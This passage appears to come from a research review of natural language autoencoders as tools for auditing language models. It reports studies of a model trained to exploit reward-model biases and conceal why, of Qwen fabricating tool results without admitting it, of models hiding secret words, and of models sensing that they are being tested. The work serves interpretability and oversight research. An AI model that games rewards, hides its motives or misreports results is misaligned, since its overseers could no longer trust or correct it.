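These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. A response counts if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The measure can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test. The 50 tokens were often outside the relevant passage, and even descriptions of tokens right beside such a statement didn't mention a test. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for showing that a model has no suspicion.

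### Auditing with descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a flaw that researchers had deliberately put into a model. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about biases in the systems that score models during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. The auditor, another language model, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but not the training data, and less than 3% of the time when it had no NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

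The verbalizer in this test was a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions could have drawn on that model's knowledge about biases as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the cause was in the target's weights either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the activation contained everything in the description.

Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3-8B to build further tests around things an auditor might want to know. One measures knowledge that the model doesn't give when asked directly. They tried to determine the age of bloggers from their posts, the period of old books from extracts, and the native language of essayists from their English essays. Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the texts themselves under almost all 32 wordings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the texts alone, so the descriptions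 helped Qwen use information that a stronger reader could have found in the text.

Another test checked whether descriptions could reveal why Qwen made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose the wrong option, they asked again without the square. A correct answer meant that the square had caused the mistake, while the same wrong answer meant that Qwen would have made it anyway. A judge then tried to distinguish the two cases from descriptions of the activation at the last square. A third test used tasks that Qwen couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept cases in which Qwen invented a result without admitting it, and looked for descriptions that indicated the result was invented, such as "mock license records". Scores on this third test also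 varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

They tracked the scores, averaged over 12 runs, through 500 rounds of training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, recovery of secret words and of concepts added by steering mostly kept improving, while the scores for misleading squares and bloggers' ages stayed flat. The scores for the period of a book and for mathematics problems fell, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Qwen had to answer the mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and a description had to name a plausible method of solution, such as Vieta's formula.

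Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor. Their descriptions have at most 150 tokens, so if naming a formula lowers the error by 0.001 and quoting a phrase from the problem lowers it by 0.01, training will favour the quotation. This makes the FVE a poor guide to when to stop training.

They also tried rewarding accuracy directly. After the 500 rounds, they trained three NLAs for another 50 while Opus 4.8 gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for its checkable claims. They added

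β·(s − 5)/4, with β = 0.0213

to the reward, so a description with a score of 9 gained 0.0213 and one with a score of 1 lost the same amount. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear cost was a lower sensitivity to concepts added by steering.

Rewarding accuracy from the beginning made the descriptions vague. One text was an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA rewarded for accuracy described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. This was true but less specific, and an auditor could learn little from it. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward did not directly encourage accuracy in the claims that matter most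 in an audit.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

The flat scores for misleading squares fit an earlier result that Bazzani and Mossing cite. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether descriptions of activations help predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt, reasoning that a good explanation of a behaviour should make such predictions possible.

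In one case, Gemma 3 read a program containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names evidently misled it, because when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", which doesn't affect the calculation, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

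A language model collected thousands of such cases, mostly from real users' conversations, and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the claims in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an explanation that had seemed worth testing.

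Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of learned directions with short labels. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma 3 or Qwen3-8B.

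Karvonen and colleagues tried to find an improvement by repeating the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, varying the number of tokens and calls, and having Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool. None of this helped. The predictors used the tools, and the output sometimes led them to the right answer, but it misled them or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the gain.

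The content of the descriptions suggests why. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the true claims. An activation is a single point in a computation, and its effect depends on the layers that follow. In the toy network that adds two numbers and prints "large" above 3, a description could correctly give the sum as 5. Predicting whether the network would still print "large" if the sum dropped to 4 or 2 also requires knowing the threshold, which can't be read from the sum.

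Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with another prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved on new cases too. But these models read the whole conversation, so their success doesn't show that the information was in any one activation.

The test doesn't measure whether a description of an activation is accurate, since an accurate description can be useless for this kind of prediction. It also excludes steering and other interventions, because a predictor that could change the input or the activations could nearly run the experiment itself. NLAs may still be more useful for finding flaws that narrow training put into a model, as in the audit of Haiku 3.5, than for explaining ordinary behaviour.

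### The argument that NLAs identify without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't support the part of a description that readers care about most. The argument has these steps:

1. A description is faithful if the role it gives an activation is the role that the activation actually plays in producing the output.
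2. The reconstruction score measures only how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description.
3. A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still leave out its role or get it wrong.
4. A good score is therefore not evidence that the description is faithful.
5. Some other test has to supply that evidence, but for hidden goals and deception in a real model, nobody knows the right answer to test against.

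Their example is a description with two parts. One lists apologetic words that go with the activation, such as "sorry", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The apologetic words may be enough to find the right region of activation space, in which case deleting the claim leaves the score unchanged. If the claim does improve the score, it does so by moving the rebuilt vector closer to the original, and a false claim that moved the vector equally far in the same direction would get the same credit.

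In the steering experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that it comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also think it leaves open what the activation represents. It could be a belief about rewards, the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and steering might affect all of these in the same way. They read the results on evaluation awareness similarly. Something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but it could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

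The experiment with deleted claims is a more direct reply, because the reconstructor depended more on true claims than on false ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that it also depended more on related false claims than on unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness and true claims are usually the closest. The experiment also included only claims about the text, so it didn't test claims about an activation's role.

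The fourth step is convincing as a point about proof, but it doesn't show that claims about roles are usually false or that the score is unrelated to their truth. If an activation contains information about what the model is about to do, and the reconstructor responds to words roughly according to their normal meanings, a true claim about what the model is about to do may well give a better reconstruction than most false ones. How often this happens would need to be measured.

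*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether reconstruction can expose false claims about the text, using one published NLA. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the description of an activation with descriptions from eight other conversations. The activation reconstructed from the right description was closer to the original activation in all 320 comparisons. The paper then compared descriptions with fluent copies in which a single claim had been made false. In a sample of 35, the unaltered description gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. This is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so it is compatible with no ability to distinguish the two, but also with a success rate of around 70%.

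A hidden code doesn't seem to be the reason. When an unrelated model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, the score moved only 2.1% of the way to that of another activation's description. The test also favoured the NLA, because it used the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret. However, Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as the true one, and such descriptions often contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false texts. The results still suggest that the score is insensitive to small errors even in claims about the text, the kind Šekrst and Geld had said reconstruction can support.

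The fifth step is too strong, partly because of a test that Šekrst and Geld themselves propose. A researcher changes one claim in a description and rebuilds the vector from both the original and the edited version. If the two vectors are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so it could also work on a real model that might have a hidden goal. A positive result would leave some uncertainty about what the steering had changed, as in the experiment with rewards, but a failed prediction would count against the claim.

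Šekrst and Geld also recommend listing claims about an activation's role separately from the rest of the description, and marking them as hypotheses until they pass such a test. They want each NLA to come with its rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often its claims about the model are wrong. That rate is easy to measure, but the rate of false claims about the model could be lower.

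### Describing what training changed

An auditor may want to know how further training has changed a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether an NLA can describe the difference between the new model's activation and the original model's at the same token. Such a difference is unlike anything the verbalizer received in training, and it lacks the component that all of a model's activations share.

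The study first checked whether descriptions follow simple arithmetic, using analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy". It computed

h(France) + h(Rome) − h(Paris)

and counted how often the description mentioned "Italy". Across four open models and about 30,000 analogies, descriptions named the missing word 80 to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never mentioned the word that had been subtracted. "Rome" alone might suggest "Italy", so the researchers looked separately at analogies where the third word by itself never produced the answer. The rate was still 77 to 82%.

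An NLA can also work on a lightly retrained version of its model. The FVE changed little for most such versions of Qwen and Gemma. It fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 for a secret word they had been trained to hide. The original NLA was no longer usable on a version of Qwen after extensive further training on code.

With the secret-word models, the difference often revealed the word at tokens before the user's message. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so an auditor doesn't need to find a prompt that brings out the hidden behaviour, and the model doesn't have to write anything. The researchers also trained the verbalizer further, rewarding it for naming the secret words of six models, and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that contained the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while wrong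 secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Broader changes were harder to identify. Three models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. A language model tried to work out from the NLA's descriptions what the training had been about, and scored an average of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering. When it could only question the models, without any of these tools, it scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the style of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing, so the language model took the style to be the main finding.
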